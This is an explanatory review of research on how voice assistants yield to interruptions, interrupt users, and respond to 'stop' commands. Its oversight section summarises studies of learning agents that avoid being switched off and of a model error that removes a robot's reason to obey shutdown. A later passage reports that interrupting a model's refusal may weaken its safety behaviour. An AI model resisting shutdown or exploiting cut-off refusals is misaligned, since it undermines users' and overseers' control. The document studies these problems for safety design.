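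The always-yielding robot's score of 85 per cent assumes that every stop for agreement or help is a failure, which gives it 17 failures. The researchers' own results call this assumption into question. Their robot stopped for agreement twice by mistake, and the coders counted both cases as successes. If stopping had worked as well for the other 14 agreements, the always-yielding robot would have scored 99 per cent.

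That figure is probably too generous. In one of the two cases, the user had said, "Oh, go ahead and keep going," which invites the robot to continue more clearly than an "okay" does. Users who tolerate one needless stop may also find a dozen maddening. The coders judged each interruption separately, so they were unlikely to notice this cumulative annoyance.

Whether a robot should stop for every interruption also depends on how many of them are attempts to take the floor. In the study, three quarters were, because the researchers had set out to provoke them. Such attempts were much rarer in the friendly conversations behind Duplex Cue, where a robot that always stopped would have done so needlessly far more often.

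### Agents that make the user wait

An earlier experiment, *Let Me Finish First* (Cumbal, Kantharaju and colleagues, 2024), did compare yielding to interruptions with continuing to speak. Forty adults, in pairs, questioned three animated aliens who were secretly planning an invasion. Each pair had about five minutes per alien to collect five pieces of information, and the aliens spoke in long sentences that invited interruption. A hidden operator interpreted what people said so that misunderstandings wouldn't spoil the comparison, but the software decided when the aliens spoke.

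One alien ignored interruptions. Another stopped, answered the question and resumed where it had left off. The third stopped and listened to the whole question, but then said something like "Hold on, let me finish first" and completed its point before answering.

| | Ignored the user | Answered, then resumed | Finished first, then answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability, out of 5 | 3.83 | 3.76 | 3.11 |
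| Answers collected, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.85 | 4.15 |
| Pairs that preferred it | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Participants least liked the alien that finished its thought before responding, and they got no more information from it than from the one that ignored them. Many pairs called it rude. With the alien that answered at once, people collected nearly all the information and found it easiest to get a turn to speak.

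People liked the alien that ignored them about as much as the one that answered, which is odd because a person who ignored them would seem to be snubbing them. Cumbal and colleagues suggest that participants put the silence down to technical limits, but that "let me finish first" showed the alien had heard them and thought its own words mattered more. If so, a machine that acknowledges an interruption before overriding it may offend people more than one that seems not to hear. People will be less ready to blame silence on technical limits as they get used to assistants that can listen while talking.

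The experiment put the floor-holding alien at a disadvantage. Participants needed their answers more than anything it had to say, its wording was blunt, and it produced too much filler with eight of the twenty pairs. With the answering alien, three pairs got stuck in a loop that ended the conversation early. The participants worked in technology and knew more about robots than most people do. Cumbal and colleagues say that a less competitive setting might give different results.

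Their data also bear on whether a machine that gives way encourages people to interrupt it. Participants overlapped with the alien an average of 24 times per session when it answered them, 25 times when it ignored them, and 31 times when it finished first. These differences could be due to chance, but five minutes of easy interruptions did not visibly increase how often people talked over the alien.

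Even a short delay before stopping changes how an agent comes across. In *Designing the Impression of Social Agents' Real-time Interruption Handling*, Gebhard, Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had 42 people interrupt a virtual character called Tom, for instance when he got their field of study wrong. Tom stopped either as fast as the software allowed, which took 0.6 to just under a second, or one or two seconds later. He never said why he was still talking. The longer he went on, the more dominant participants found him, and his average rating rose from 3.04 to 3.39. They also rated him as less friendly and less close, but the evidence for those differences is weaker than Gebhard and colleagues suggest. Recalculating from their reported statistics gives about a 12 per cent chance of a difference that large arising by accident for friendliness, and 7 per cent for closeness.

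### A drill sergeant and a librarian

The participant who called Luna a tool was objecting to the role Cao and colleagues had given the robot. They meant it to be a teammate, and a teammate may reasonably ask to finish. The researchers suggest that a robot with authority in a critical task should resist interruption more firmly, but warn that people tend to obey authoritative robots even when the robots are wrong.

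Jeon and Choi (2026), in *PersonaKit (PK)*, varied the role while keeping the voice and language model the same. Five people talked to eight characters, each in three versions. One version always yielded. Another chose at random among yielding, resuming, acknowledging the user before continuing, and talking over them, with odds the researchers had set for each character. In the third, the language model chose.

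For an AI assistant and a librarian, participants in 7 of 10 comparisons preferred the version that always yielded when interrupted. For a drill sergeant and a grumpy tavern keeper, they preferred it in only 2 of 10. One participant wrote of the sergeant, "I liked how he ignored me when I interrupted him."

The study had only five participants, so its result is a hint at most, as Jeon and Choi acknowledge. The floor-holding versions also gave way more than their descriptions suggest. Jeon and Choi explain that the system always cut its audio the moment the user spoke, then needed one or two seconds to decide what to do next, so even the sergeant fell silent before finishing his order. Still, the result agrees with what Luna's critics said. People can enjoy a character that won't be interrupted, but most of these participants wanted something called an assistant to stop when they spoke.

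### Stopping without dropping the point

When a voice assistant stops because a user interrupts, the user may miss something they need. Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Patients Cut In*, using simulated follow-up calls after cataract surgery. They chose four language models that were fast enough for phone calls. A patient asked about sensitivity to light, and each model had to explain when to seek help. A simulator cut the answer off partway and had the patient change the subject. Each model then received only the words it had delivered, plus the new question.

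When the patient interrupted with a new question, all four models left the required advice incomplete in 30 out of 30 trials. They typically answered the question and did not go back to the advice. Without an interruption, three of the models never failed and the fourth failed four times. When the patient instead broke in with "okay, thanks", the results varied by model, but every model still did worse than without an interruption.

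Such sharp changes of subject seem to be uncommon in practice. In 35 real calls with a deployed agent, Ellis and colleagues found 27 overlaps during safety-critical parts, and only three were of this competitive kind. In the simulations, they also found that prefacing an interruption with "sorry to interrupt" changed how often some models recovered by tens of percentage points and made one recover less often, although a patient's chance of hearing a safety warning shouldn't depend on how politely they interrupt.

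Luna's rules would protect the warning only if the patient interrupted within the first five seconds. After that, the robot yields and composes a new reply, which is how the four models lost their warnings. The alien that stopped, answered and then resumed is a better example for this situation, because users got their answer without waiting and the agent still returned to its point. A medical assistant's software would have to store the undelivered warning and return to it before the call ended. A patient who had said "stop" could then get silence first and hear the warning when they next spoke.

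## Assistants that interrupt their users

An assistant that yields whenever its user speaks can still interrupt them. Most voice systems have waited for a set length of silence to decide that a turn is over, but people also pause mid-turn to find a word or make up their minds. Stanford HAI's *Is It My Turn Yet?* (2022) gives a real example in which Alexa asks which historical person the user would love to meet. The user says, "Hmm…historical person…maybe, uh, Martin Luther King J–", and Alexa breaks in with a random thought about history class.

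Assistants at that time typically waited between 0.7 and 1 second. A longer wait would have let this user finish, but no single length works well, because pauses within a turn are on average longer than the gaps between turns, according to research cited in *You have interrupted me again!* (Addlesee and Eshghi, 2024). For recorded Turkish speech, *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) calculates that a system with a fixed waiting time must wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to avoid interrupting more than a tenth of pauses. That is more than six times the average gap between human speakers. Adding a language model to estimate from the words whether the speaker had finished shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second.

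A longer wait can also simply delay the interruption. In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) tested speech systems on 300 pauses from unscripted conversations where the real listener had kept quiet and the speaker went on. OpenAI's GPT Realtime spoke during 26 per cent of the pauses when set to wait 0.3 seconds, and 17 per cent when set to wait 0.5 seconds. But the systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI hardly ever stayed silent, and most of their replies came after the person had started talking again. With an OpenAI setting that waits longer and takes the user's words into account, the system spoke during only 6 per cent of pauses, but in 88 per cent of cases it spoke after the person had resumed, typically six seconds into what they said next.

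Bastani and Modarressi chose lively conversations and pauses likely to prompt an interruption, so these rates are higher than users would normally meet. The full-duplex models stayed silent somewhat more often, PersonaPlex at 22 per cent of the pauses and Moshi at 39 per cent.

GPT-Live seems less likely to interrupt users when they pause. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, inserted 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle of 30 sentences, and GPT-Live waited for the rest in 21 to 23 of them. Some of this apparent waiting may be delay, though, because its speech took about 1.5 seconds to reach the researchers' computer. When they removed this delay from their calculations, its overall timing score fell from 86 to 56 per cent.

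### Who gets cut off

People who stutter sometimes have blocks, when their speech stops for a moment, often silently. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang et al., 2023) reports a survey of 61 people who stutter in the United States. Being cut off was the most common reason they gave for not using voice assistants more, chosen by 36 of the 59 who answered. One participant said that having to speak before the assistant cut them off "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse".

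Lea and colleagues at Apple then measured the problem on 5,370 requests from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. They used a detector that Apple had set to cut off 3 per cent of requests from the general public. It cut off 23.8 per cent of the requests from people who stutter, and more than half of the requests from seven of them. Next they raised the detector's threshold, using recordings from a separate group of people with mild, moderate or severe stutters.

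| Detector tuned on | Requests cut off | Median delay after the user finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 23.8% | 0.45 s |
| People with mild stutters | 4.9% | 1.67 s |
| People with moderate stutters | 2.5% | 2.19 s |
| People with severe stutters | 0.8% | 3.10 s |

A quick default setting therefore saves most users about a second per request, but it is more likely to cut off people who pause. A request that the assistant cuts off usually fails, whereas a slow answer is only irritating.

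A personal setting would spare everyone else the delay. However, 40 of the 61 people surveyed said that their speech changes from day to day, so a setting based on one assessment would sometimes be wrong. *Cripping AI* (2026) objects to the assessments themselves. It describes newer research and advocacy that treat stuttering as a valid way of speaking, defined by the speaker's experience rather than by a count of disfluencies. It also reports that speech systems built for fluency and speed still often fail people who stutter. All 27 of Lea and colleagues' participants who had a device with a button to hold while speaking found it useful, because it let them mark the end of their turn. The button needs no assessment, but it does require a free hand, and people often use voice assistants to avoid using their hands.

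*Evaluating Older Users' Experiences with Commercial Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes that older people also tend to pause more often and for longer. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, a study of Black older adults who looked for health information with a Google Home, one participant mentioned being a borderline diabetic and asked for information on preventing diabetes. The device stopped listening after "is there any information" and talked about glucose intolerance in general. In response, participants planned their questions more carefully, but this often made them pause more, which increased the chance of another interruption.

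Language learners, by contrast, pause more inside clauses than between them, according to research described in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026). Software that considers the words should handle these pauses more easily, since a clause that breaks off halfway is clearly unfinished. The robot in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) takes this approach, combining a model that processes the user's words with one that processes both voices. It can wait through a pause of up to three seconds but reply after half a second when the turn sounds complete. The same method could still have failed on the diabetes question, because "is there any information" can pass for a complete question.

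Speak reported that interruptions by its language tutor fell by almost 80 per cent with GPT-Live-1. This is an early result from a customer, published by OpenAI, which sells the model. OpenAI attributes the drop to giving learners more time to think, but doesn't say how many learners took part or how long the tutor kept them waiting after they had finished. Apple's detector shows that a system can cut interruptions by 79 per cent just by raising its threshold.

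### Helping someone finish a sentence

When a speaker trails off mid-sentence, listeners sometimes suggest an ending or ask for one instead of waiting. Addlesee and Eshghi argue that assistants should learn to do this for people with dementia, who pause longer and more often than most. If the user says, "When is the next train to…" and stops, the assistant would ask, "To where?" This lets an assistant that has cut in too soon get the rest of the request instead of answering half of it.

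When written questions were cut off partway, asking for the missing part worked better than having a language model guess it. Addlesee and Eshghi also collected 3,000 of these clarifying questions from people and used them to test language models. In 2024, only the larger models could produce suitable questions, and only after seeing examples. Current models could probably do this easily. It is harder to tell from tests on text whether people with dementia would welcome the questions.

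Some other users wouldn't. One of Lea and colleagues' participants said that people often try to speak for them, and that an assistant doing the same made them want to use it even less. A prompt may be welcome when a user has lost a word, but a user who already knows the next word needs only time. The silence sounds the same in both cases, so the assistant would need to learn from the user whether to prompt or wait.

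### Asking the assistant to break in

Some interruptions are intentional. In May 2026, Thinking Machines said its full-duplex model could follow a request like "interrupt when I say something wrong". An assistant that speaks only after a turn detector identifies the end of the user's turn can't do this, even if it understands the request.

The company wrote two tests of this ability. TimeSpeak checks whether a model starts speaking at times the user sets. In one example, a user practising breathing wants a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds until they ask the model to stop. CueSpeak checks whether the model responds to something the user says while the user is still speaking. One user asks for the right word in their original language each time they slip into another. A language model grades the responses and gives credit only if both the content and the timing are right.

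Thinking Machines reports that the model scored 64.7 per cent on TimeSpeak and 81.7 per cent on CueSpeak, while OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, at its lowest reasoning setting, scored 4.3 and 2.9 per cent. GPT-realtime-2 scored low mostly because it is designed to wait for turns to end, and the CueSpeak items give full marks only if a model talks over the user. The results show that a model can learn to interrupt on cue, at least on examples its own developer wrote.

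In September 2026, Xing, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct-Bench*, tested twelve other systems on similar tasks. Sometimes a profile written before the conversation told the system when to interrupt, sometimes the user asked for it while talking, and sometimes the system had to see the need for itself. In one trial, for instance, the user proposed to weigh job candidates' marriage and pregnancy plans. An interruption counted only if it made a suitable point before the user finished. Separate trials required the system to keep silent, as in a listening exam. These are the results for five of the systems:

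| System | Interrupted correctly: profile | Interrupted correctly: user asked | Interrupted correctly: no instruction | Kept silent: profile | Kept silent: user asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 VoiceChat | 50.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 28.8% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 18.8% | 16.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Native Audio | 8.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
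| GPT Realtime 2.1 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 38.8% | 3.8% |

The highest score in each of the three interruption columns is also the highest among all twelve systems. Nemotron was the best at interrupting under a profile, but it never kept silent when a profile required it, so part of its success may come from talking too readily. GPT Realtime 2.1, by contrast, nearly always spoke too late, although Xing and colleagues rated what it said more highly than any other system's responses.

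He and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the assistant had to correct a grammatical mistake between 0.05 and 0.3 seconds after the wrong word, while the user was still talking. None of the seven systems they tested, including GPT-Live, managed it. Few people would either, since choosing between two prepared responses takes longer than that, so they would usually have to anticipate the mistake. Neither study included Thinking Machines' model.

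### When people welcome it

*May I Interrupt?* reports an online survey in which people rated eight scenarios where a smart speaker started a conversation by itself. The ratings were surprisingly positive, although participants worried about privacy, losing control, and the speaker interrupting what they were doing with other people. Because the scenarios were imagined, participants may have approved of reminders they would find unwelcome in real life, such as during an argument.

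Studies closer to real use suggest that how an assistant interrupts matters. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work showing that people generally value help they didn't ask for, but prefer that the assistant first give a subtle signal, such as a soft chime, or ask permission.

The subject of an interruption also matters. *ProVoice* (2026) describes an experiment with an in-car assistant that spoke unprompted and was secretly operated by a person. On average, 82.5 per cent of drivers were likely to approve a suggestion faster when it directly concerned the journey, such as a new route or a parking space, than when it was less closely related, such as scheduling an appointment or taking a break because of tiredness. This makes drivers' approval an awkward basis for deciding when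 an assistant may speak, because a tired driver may need the suggestion to take a break more than one about parking.

*Jarvis* (2026) describes a working agent with a cautious design that joins meetings and contributes without being asked. It prepares a remark, then holds it until there has been a long silence, nobody is speaking and the sound level has stayed low for a set time. It stops talking as soon as someone speaks for more than a moment, but not for a brief "mhm". In another mode, it raises a virtual hand and waits for someone to say its name or "go ahead, agent".

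Jarvis therefore almost never interrupts anyone on purpose. It could still do so by accident, because a participant's block can produce the long, quiet gap it waits for. The hand-raising mode avoids this by letting the people in the meeting decide when Jarvis speaks.

### Should the right to interrupt run both ways?

In human conversation, both speakers have some right to interrupt. Even servants who were told to speak only when spoken to would presumably have interrupted to warn of a fire. An assistant that must always yield and may never interrupt is more restricted than they were, because it can't warn its user of a danger or a mistake until the user stops talking.

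An assistant can often wait for the user to finish without any harm. If the user says, "I'll take the express from Central, and then I need to sort out the hotel," and the express is leaving from North station today, the assistant can correct the station at the end of the sentence. Waiting does harm if the damage will be done before the user finishes, as when a driver is chatting while approaching the wrong exit, or if the correction makes sense only right after the error, as with a mispronounced word. It also does harm when the user talks for minutes at a time, for instance while dictating a report based on a wrong figure.

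So the argument from symmetry supports letting assistants interrupt sometimes, but not as freely as users do. A friend may interrupt because they have something to say, but an assistant speaks for the user's benefit, so its only good reason to interrupt is that the user would want it to.

Even a limited power to interrupt conflicts with a rule that the assistant must stop whenever the user speaks. The user is already speaking when the assistant breaks in, so the rule would cut off a warning at its first syllable. A designer who wants both has to loosen the rule. The assistant could have two seconds to give a short warning ("Wrong exit, stay left") before it yields, or it could talk through the user's current sentence and stop if the user starts a new one. Either way, the assistant briefly keeps talking while the user is speaking. People who want machines always to stop for people would have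 to accept this or accept that the warning comes late.

### With permission, or in an emergency

They might reply that the assistant should interrupt only with the user's permission or in an emergency. Permission suits a language tutor because the learner has chosen to be interrupted, knows what the interruptions are for, and can withdraw the request. It is less dependable when people give it mid-conversation, since the best of Xing and colleagues' systems acted on it correctly in only 16.3 per cent of trials. A learner who has asked for corrections may take the assistant's silence to mean that a sentence was right, and would then be worse off than one who never asked.

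A user's permission to be interrupted can also become outdated. Long-term studies cited in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) find that people's expectations of an assistant develop along with their daily routines. Someone who enjoyed being corrected during lessons may not want it while telling a story to a friend in the same room, and the friend never agreed to it. The assistant can ask each time with a chime or a raised hand, which works for correcting the wrong station but takes too long when the user is about to take the wrong exit.

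Emergencies have to be an exception because nobody can give permission for dangers they haven't thought of. *FLEXI* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four systems would interrupt a user who was describing an emergency. Google's Gemini never did, although its replies after the user had finished showed the most awareness of the emergency (2.19 out of 5). Moshi interrupted 39 per cent of the time and Freeze-Omni 54 per cent, but Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to bad turn-taking, since what the systems said rarely addressed the danger. All four have newer rivals, but the results for GPT Realtime 2.1 suggest that recognising a problem and speaking up in time were still separate skills in late 2026.

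An assistant that did speak up would also raise false alarms. As early as 2024, Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Model*, built a model that decided for itself when to interrupt, and an automated evaluation found 54.7 per cent of its interruptions appropriate. Emergencies are much rarer than ordinary reasons to interrupt, which makes a good rate harder to reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user turn in 1,000 reveals a real danger, and that the assistant catches 95 per cent of these but also reacts to 1 per cent of harmless turns. Over 1,000 turns it would give, on average,

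0.001 × 1,000 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct warnings and 0.01 × 999 ≈ 10 false ones.

About eleven of every twelve interruptions would be needless. By the reasoning Raux and Eskenazi applied to stopping, the assistant should still interrupt if missing a danger is more than about ten and a half times as bad as interrupting for nothing. A fire easily meets that standard, but a missed train probably doesn't. The calculation also assumes that users keep the feature on, and someone may turn it off after ten false alarms, before the real one.

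## The spoken stop command and human oversight

Some people who want an assistant to stop whenever its user speaks care more about control than convenience. An AI system may misunderstand its instructions or get its facts wrong, and its user is often the first to notice. The user needs a way to halt the system that doesn't depend on the system's own judgment, because a system that is wrong about its task may well be wrong about whether to stop. Speaking is quicker than finding a button, so these people conclude that speaking should be enough to stop it.

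Most of this argument supports having a reliable way to halt a system, but it doesn't follow that every sound the user makes should halt it.

### Machines that accept being halted

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how a machine that learns from rewards would react if people repeatedly stopped it. In their example, a robot earns a reward for sorting boxes in a warehouse and a bigger one for fetching boxes from outside. It often rains, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors.

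Suppose, with invented numbers, that fetching is worth 10 and sorting 6. If rain means the robot is carried indoors with no reward on half of its trips, fetching earns only 5 on average. A robot that goes by its average results will learn to avoid interruption by staying inside to sort, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes whenever the weather allowed. If being carried indoors happened to come with a reward, the robot could learn to seek interruption instead.

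Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a period when someone else chooses the robot's actions. A learner is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value from the best thing the robot could do next, even if someone forces it to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses what the robot does next, so forced moves lower that estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and they modified Sarsa so that it is too.

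Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to let someone switch it off. In their game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. If $U$ is the action's value to the person, and switching off is worth zero, then

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

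The left side is what the robot can expect from waiting, since a person who knows what they want will allow the action only if it is good for them. The right side is what the robot can expect from the better of its two options without asking, which are to act or to switch itself off.

Take an agent that is about to buy a plane ticket. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the user wants this flight, which would be worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that they don't, which would cost them 8. Its options are worth:

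- buying now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the user to allow or stop the purchase: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does best by waiting because the user knows something it doesn't. If the user gives the wrong answer a fraction $e$ of the time, the value of waiting drops to 6 − 9.2$e$, which is below 2.8 once they are wrong more than about 35 per cent of the time. An agent that is already certain the user wants the flight gains nothing by waiting.

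*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that a programming error in a robot's model of human preferences can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued for considering systems whose obedience depends on less, for example only on one small module that engineers have checked.

The 2016 and 2017 papers are about halting what a machine does, not about a person talking over it. Pressing an off switch indicates that the person objects, whereas "mhm" usually indicates that they don't. In the conversations used for Duplex Cue, 87 per cent of the listeners' remarks were not attempts to take the floor. An assistant that treats every sound as a press of the switch is therefore like the agent whose user is usually wrong, and the case for deferring is weakest for that agent.

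### The sound, the turn and the task

When a user says "stop", they may want to stop the sound coming out of the speaker, the assistant's turn (its attempt to go on talking), or the task the assistant is carrying out.

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant built on GPT-Live to book the 9.10 flight to Lisbon on Friday. GPT-Live delegates the booking to a background model and keeps talking. The background model finds the flight after six seconds. At eight seconds the app sends the airline a payment, and at eleven the airline confirms the booking. Meanwhile, as the assistant is explaining the baggage rules, the user says "stop".

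A user who says "stop" while a voice assistant is booking a ticket may want quiet because someone is at the door. They may want to speak, perhaps to ask for an aisle seat. Or they may have remembered that the meeting is on Thursday and want to stop the purchase, in which case it helps little if the assistant goes quiet but still buys the ticket.

Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live keeps speech and delegated work on separate paths so that a slow tool can't hold up the conversation. Because of this separation, stopping the speech doesn't affect the work, as OpenAI's delegation guide states. OpenAI's introduction for developers leaves it to the app whether to finish or cancel the work when a caller interrupts. OpenAI's prompting guide distinguishes "Stop talking", which asks the assistant to yield, from "Cancel my booking", which asks the background system to act.

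Here is what each way of stopping GPT-Live affects:

| What happens | Sound | Turn | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says "stop" | Ends if the model yields | Ends if the model yields | Continues unless something passes on a cancellation |
| The app stops playback | Ends | The model talks on, unheard | Continues |
| The app instructs the model to stop speaking | Ends if the model complies | Ends if the model complies | Continues |
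| The app cancels the booking job | Continues | Continues | Ends if the cancellation arrives in time |
| The app closes the session | Ends | Ends | Queued work ends, but work in progress may finish |

Even hanging up may not prevent the purchase. According to OpenAI, when an app closes a session, a background response that is already running can finish, but one that is waiting for a result from the app can't continue. If the developer runs the background agent separately, closing the session doesn't affect it.

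What "stop" can do also depends on when the user says it. At four seconds, the agent is only searching, and the app can drop the search without harm. At twelve seconds, the user owns a ticket, and cancelling it takes a new request to the airline and perhaps a fee. At nine seconds, the payment has gone out but no answer has come back, so the app doesn't know whether there is a booking. OpenAI advises developers to check what happened before they retry an action, and to tell the user that work has been cancelled only after the cancellation has succeeded.

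OpenAI's migration guide suggests giving a request a new version number when the user corrects it, for example by saying "Actually, Thursday instead". Just before booking, the app then checks that the flight still matches the latest version. If the app checks only when the booking result comes back, it can stop the assistant from announcing the wrong flight, but the airline will already have sold the ticket.

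A plain "stop" is harder to handle than a correction because it might be either a correction or a request for quiet. Under OpenAI's template, GPT-Live should contact the background system when a correction changes the work. If GPT-Live treats "stop" as a request for quiet, the background model may never receive any sign that the user spoke.

A safer app would respond to "stop" by cutting the sound and holding back any action that is hard to reverse, such as the payment, while letting the search finish. Then it would ask, "Shall I cancel the booking as well?" A user who only wanted quiet would have to answer one short question, but the app would avoid buying an unwanted ticket as long as the payment hadn't already gone out.

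ChatGPT has a safeguard of this kind for approvals. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* explains that when an action in a connected app needs the user's approval, they must give it on screen, because Live, the GPT-Live voice mode, doesn't accept spoken approval. A misheard "yes" therefore can't approve a purchase. The page also describes a control that ends the conversation, but a task still running can then continue in text.

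The problem grows with the number of tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that a user of the desktop app can start several pieces of work in one conversation and keep talking while agents complete them. If one agent is booking a flight and another is editing a report, "stop" doesn't indicate which should halt. Pausing both until the user says which one they meant is inconvenient, but less so than stopping the wrong one.

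### Stop rules in law

EU and US law each require some automated systems to have a way of stopping them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or sort emergency calls. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A general assistant that books flights would not normally count as high-risk.

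This duty was originally to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 gives the power to stop a system to the person whom the organisation using it has put in charge. If a voice agent interviews job applicants, that person may be a recruiter, and the article doesn't entitle the applicant to silence the agent. The phrase "safe state" is also useful for the flight example, because an agent that halts between taking payment and recording the ticket leaves the user worse off than if it had stopped two seconds later.

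Since 2013, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required sales calls that use a prerecorded or artificial voice to give the person called an automatic way to opt out, by voice or by key press. The system must offer this option within two seconds of identifying the caller. When someone opts out, the system must add their number to the seller's do-not-call list and end the call immediately.

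The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. That ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the law. The FCC also began reconsidering parts of its call rules in October 2025, so the requirements may change.

An opt-out ends the sound, the turn and the sales attempt together, which is more than silencing a voice assistant usually does. But the rule covers only that specific request, so someone who says "hang on" during the pitch has no right under it to make the voice pause. Both laws resemble a reserved stop (a word, gesture or button that always halts the system) more than a duty to yield to all speech.

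### Whose "stop" counts?

An assistant in a kitchen or a car will often hear people other than its user. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, studied what happens when a bystander breaks into a user's request. In one example, a user asks, "Should we order the new pasta?" and someone else says, "No, let's just get the usual." A model that doesn't detect the change of voice may treat the reply as the user changing their mind.

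To test whether models' answers depend on who is speaking, Lee and colleagues wrote exchanges covering 26 kinds of interruption and had synthetic voices speak them. For about 2,000 exchanges whose words could plausibly have come from one person, they made a second version in a single voice. The two versions differed only in sound, so a model that gives the same answer to both isn't taking into account who is speaking.

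Existing models, including a version of GPT-4o, often treated the two voices as one speaker. Training on examples of interruption helped, but the trained model tended to rely on the wording, so it also detected interruptions when one person had merely changed their mind. Adding single-voice versions of the examples to the training made it take the voices into account. Most of the recordings were synthetic, though people rated them fairly realistic (2.63 out of 3). Lee and colleagues also collected 100 real recordings.

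These bystanders interrupted the user, not the assistant. The same confusion would matter at least as much while the assistant was speaking, because a stranger's "stop" would then work as well as the user's. OpenAI says Live is designed mainly for one-on-one conversation and is not yet optimised for several speakers. It may reply when people are talking to each other.

An assistant that notices a second speaker must still decide whether to obey them. Lee and colleagues leave this to users, but offer a sample policy. The assistant takes a bystander's remark into account only if it helps with the user's goal, for example by correcting a mistake or pointing out that the plan won't work. Under this policy, the assistant could use a friend's correction, such as "No, the meeting's on Thursday", when making a booking, but would probably ignore a child who shouts "Stop!" for no clear reason.

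Requiring the user's own voice seems right for cancelling a booking but wrong for silencing the assistant. Anyone in a factory may press the emergency stop, since a needless halt usually does far less harm than an injury. Silencing a voice assistant does even less harm, so the assistant could reasonably go quiet for anybody in the room who says "stop". Cancelling a ticket or restarting a task that somebody has paused can do real damage, so the assistant should do these only when its user tells it to. An assistant that responds only to its user's voice would prevent many accidental stops, but it would also ignore a passenger who notices that the driver is getting bad directions.

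### Raising a hand

People also stop each other without speaking, by raising a palm or leaning forward. In *VideoFDB*, Mazumdar, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems that can see and hear respond to such signals. They collected 237 clips from real two-person video calls, covering eleven kinds of behaviour. One is nonverbal interruption, in which someone breaks in with a gesture, a facial expression or another movement, sometimes while also speaking.

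For these clips, the researchers gave the system a summary of the conversation so far and told it to start talking. They then played it the recorded person's audio and video. A language model used transcripts and written descriptions of the video to grade when the system yielded and what it did afterwards. Several responses could earn a good score, because a gesture seldom has only one right response.

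Mazumdar and colleagues found that current systems could answer questions about what was in the picture but largely ignored visual signals that nobody mentioned aloud. So an assistant could describe a raised hand if asked, yet keep talking when a user raises one to stop it. Their results combine stop gestures with other signals, so they don't give a success rate for a raised palm alone.

A stop gesture would help people who can't easily speak, or who are in a room too loud for the microphone to pick out their voice. ChatGPT users can't rely on one, because Live doesn't accept video and OpenAI plans to retire Advanced Voice Mode, which does, on 11 December 2026. An on-screen button works in noise and doesn't require the assistant to interpret anything, but the user has to be able to reach it.

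### When an interruption makes the assistant less safe

OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o described anecdotal evidence that speaking over the model weakened its safety behaviour. This is a reason to doubt the control argument's assumption that interrupting a machine makes it safer. The report described similar effects from background noise, echoes and poor sound quality, but gave no figures for interruptions and no explanation.

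One possible explanation is that interruptions cut refusals short. If a user asks for something dangerous and interrupts after "I can't help with", the conversation record contains an unfinished refusal, which may restrain the model's next answer less than a complete one would. Another possible explanation is that models learn safe behaviour mostly from complete exchanges, so an interrupted one is unfamiliar. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by interrupting the same refusals at different points and comparing the replies.

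OpenAI's later testing doesn't settle the matter. For the GPT-Live system card of July 2026, OpenAI had testers try to make the models misbehave in several areas, including changes to the audio, and concluded that its protections were robust. But it did not report separately on interruptions, and its scored tests rated the models' replies to difficult prompts, not what happened when a user cut a reply off.

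Ellis and colleagues' simulated medical calls show a different kind of safety problem. The interrupted models left out advice the patient needed to hear, though they hadn't become willing to say anything harmful.

Neither result shows that an assistant should talk over its users. Advanced Voice Mode stopped for almost any sound, so OpenAI's observation can't show whether a model that kept talking would have been safer. A model that keeps talking when interrupted may be harder to manipulate because it finishes its refusals, but it may also be harder to stop when it is saying something harmful.

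OpenAI guards against harmful speech with monitors, separate programs that check what the user and the model say during the conversation. They can steer the reply, cut it off, play a spoken safety message, show written advice or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Automated monitors may interrupt and end conversations about biological or chemical weapons.

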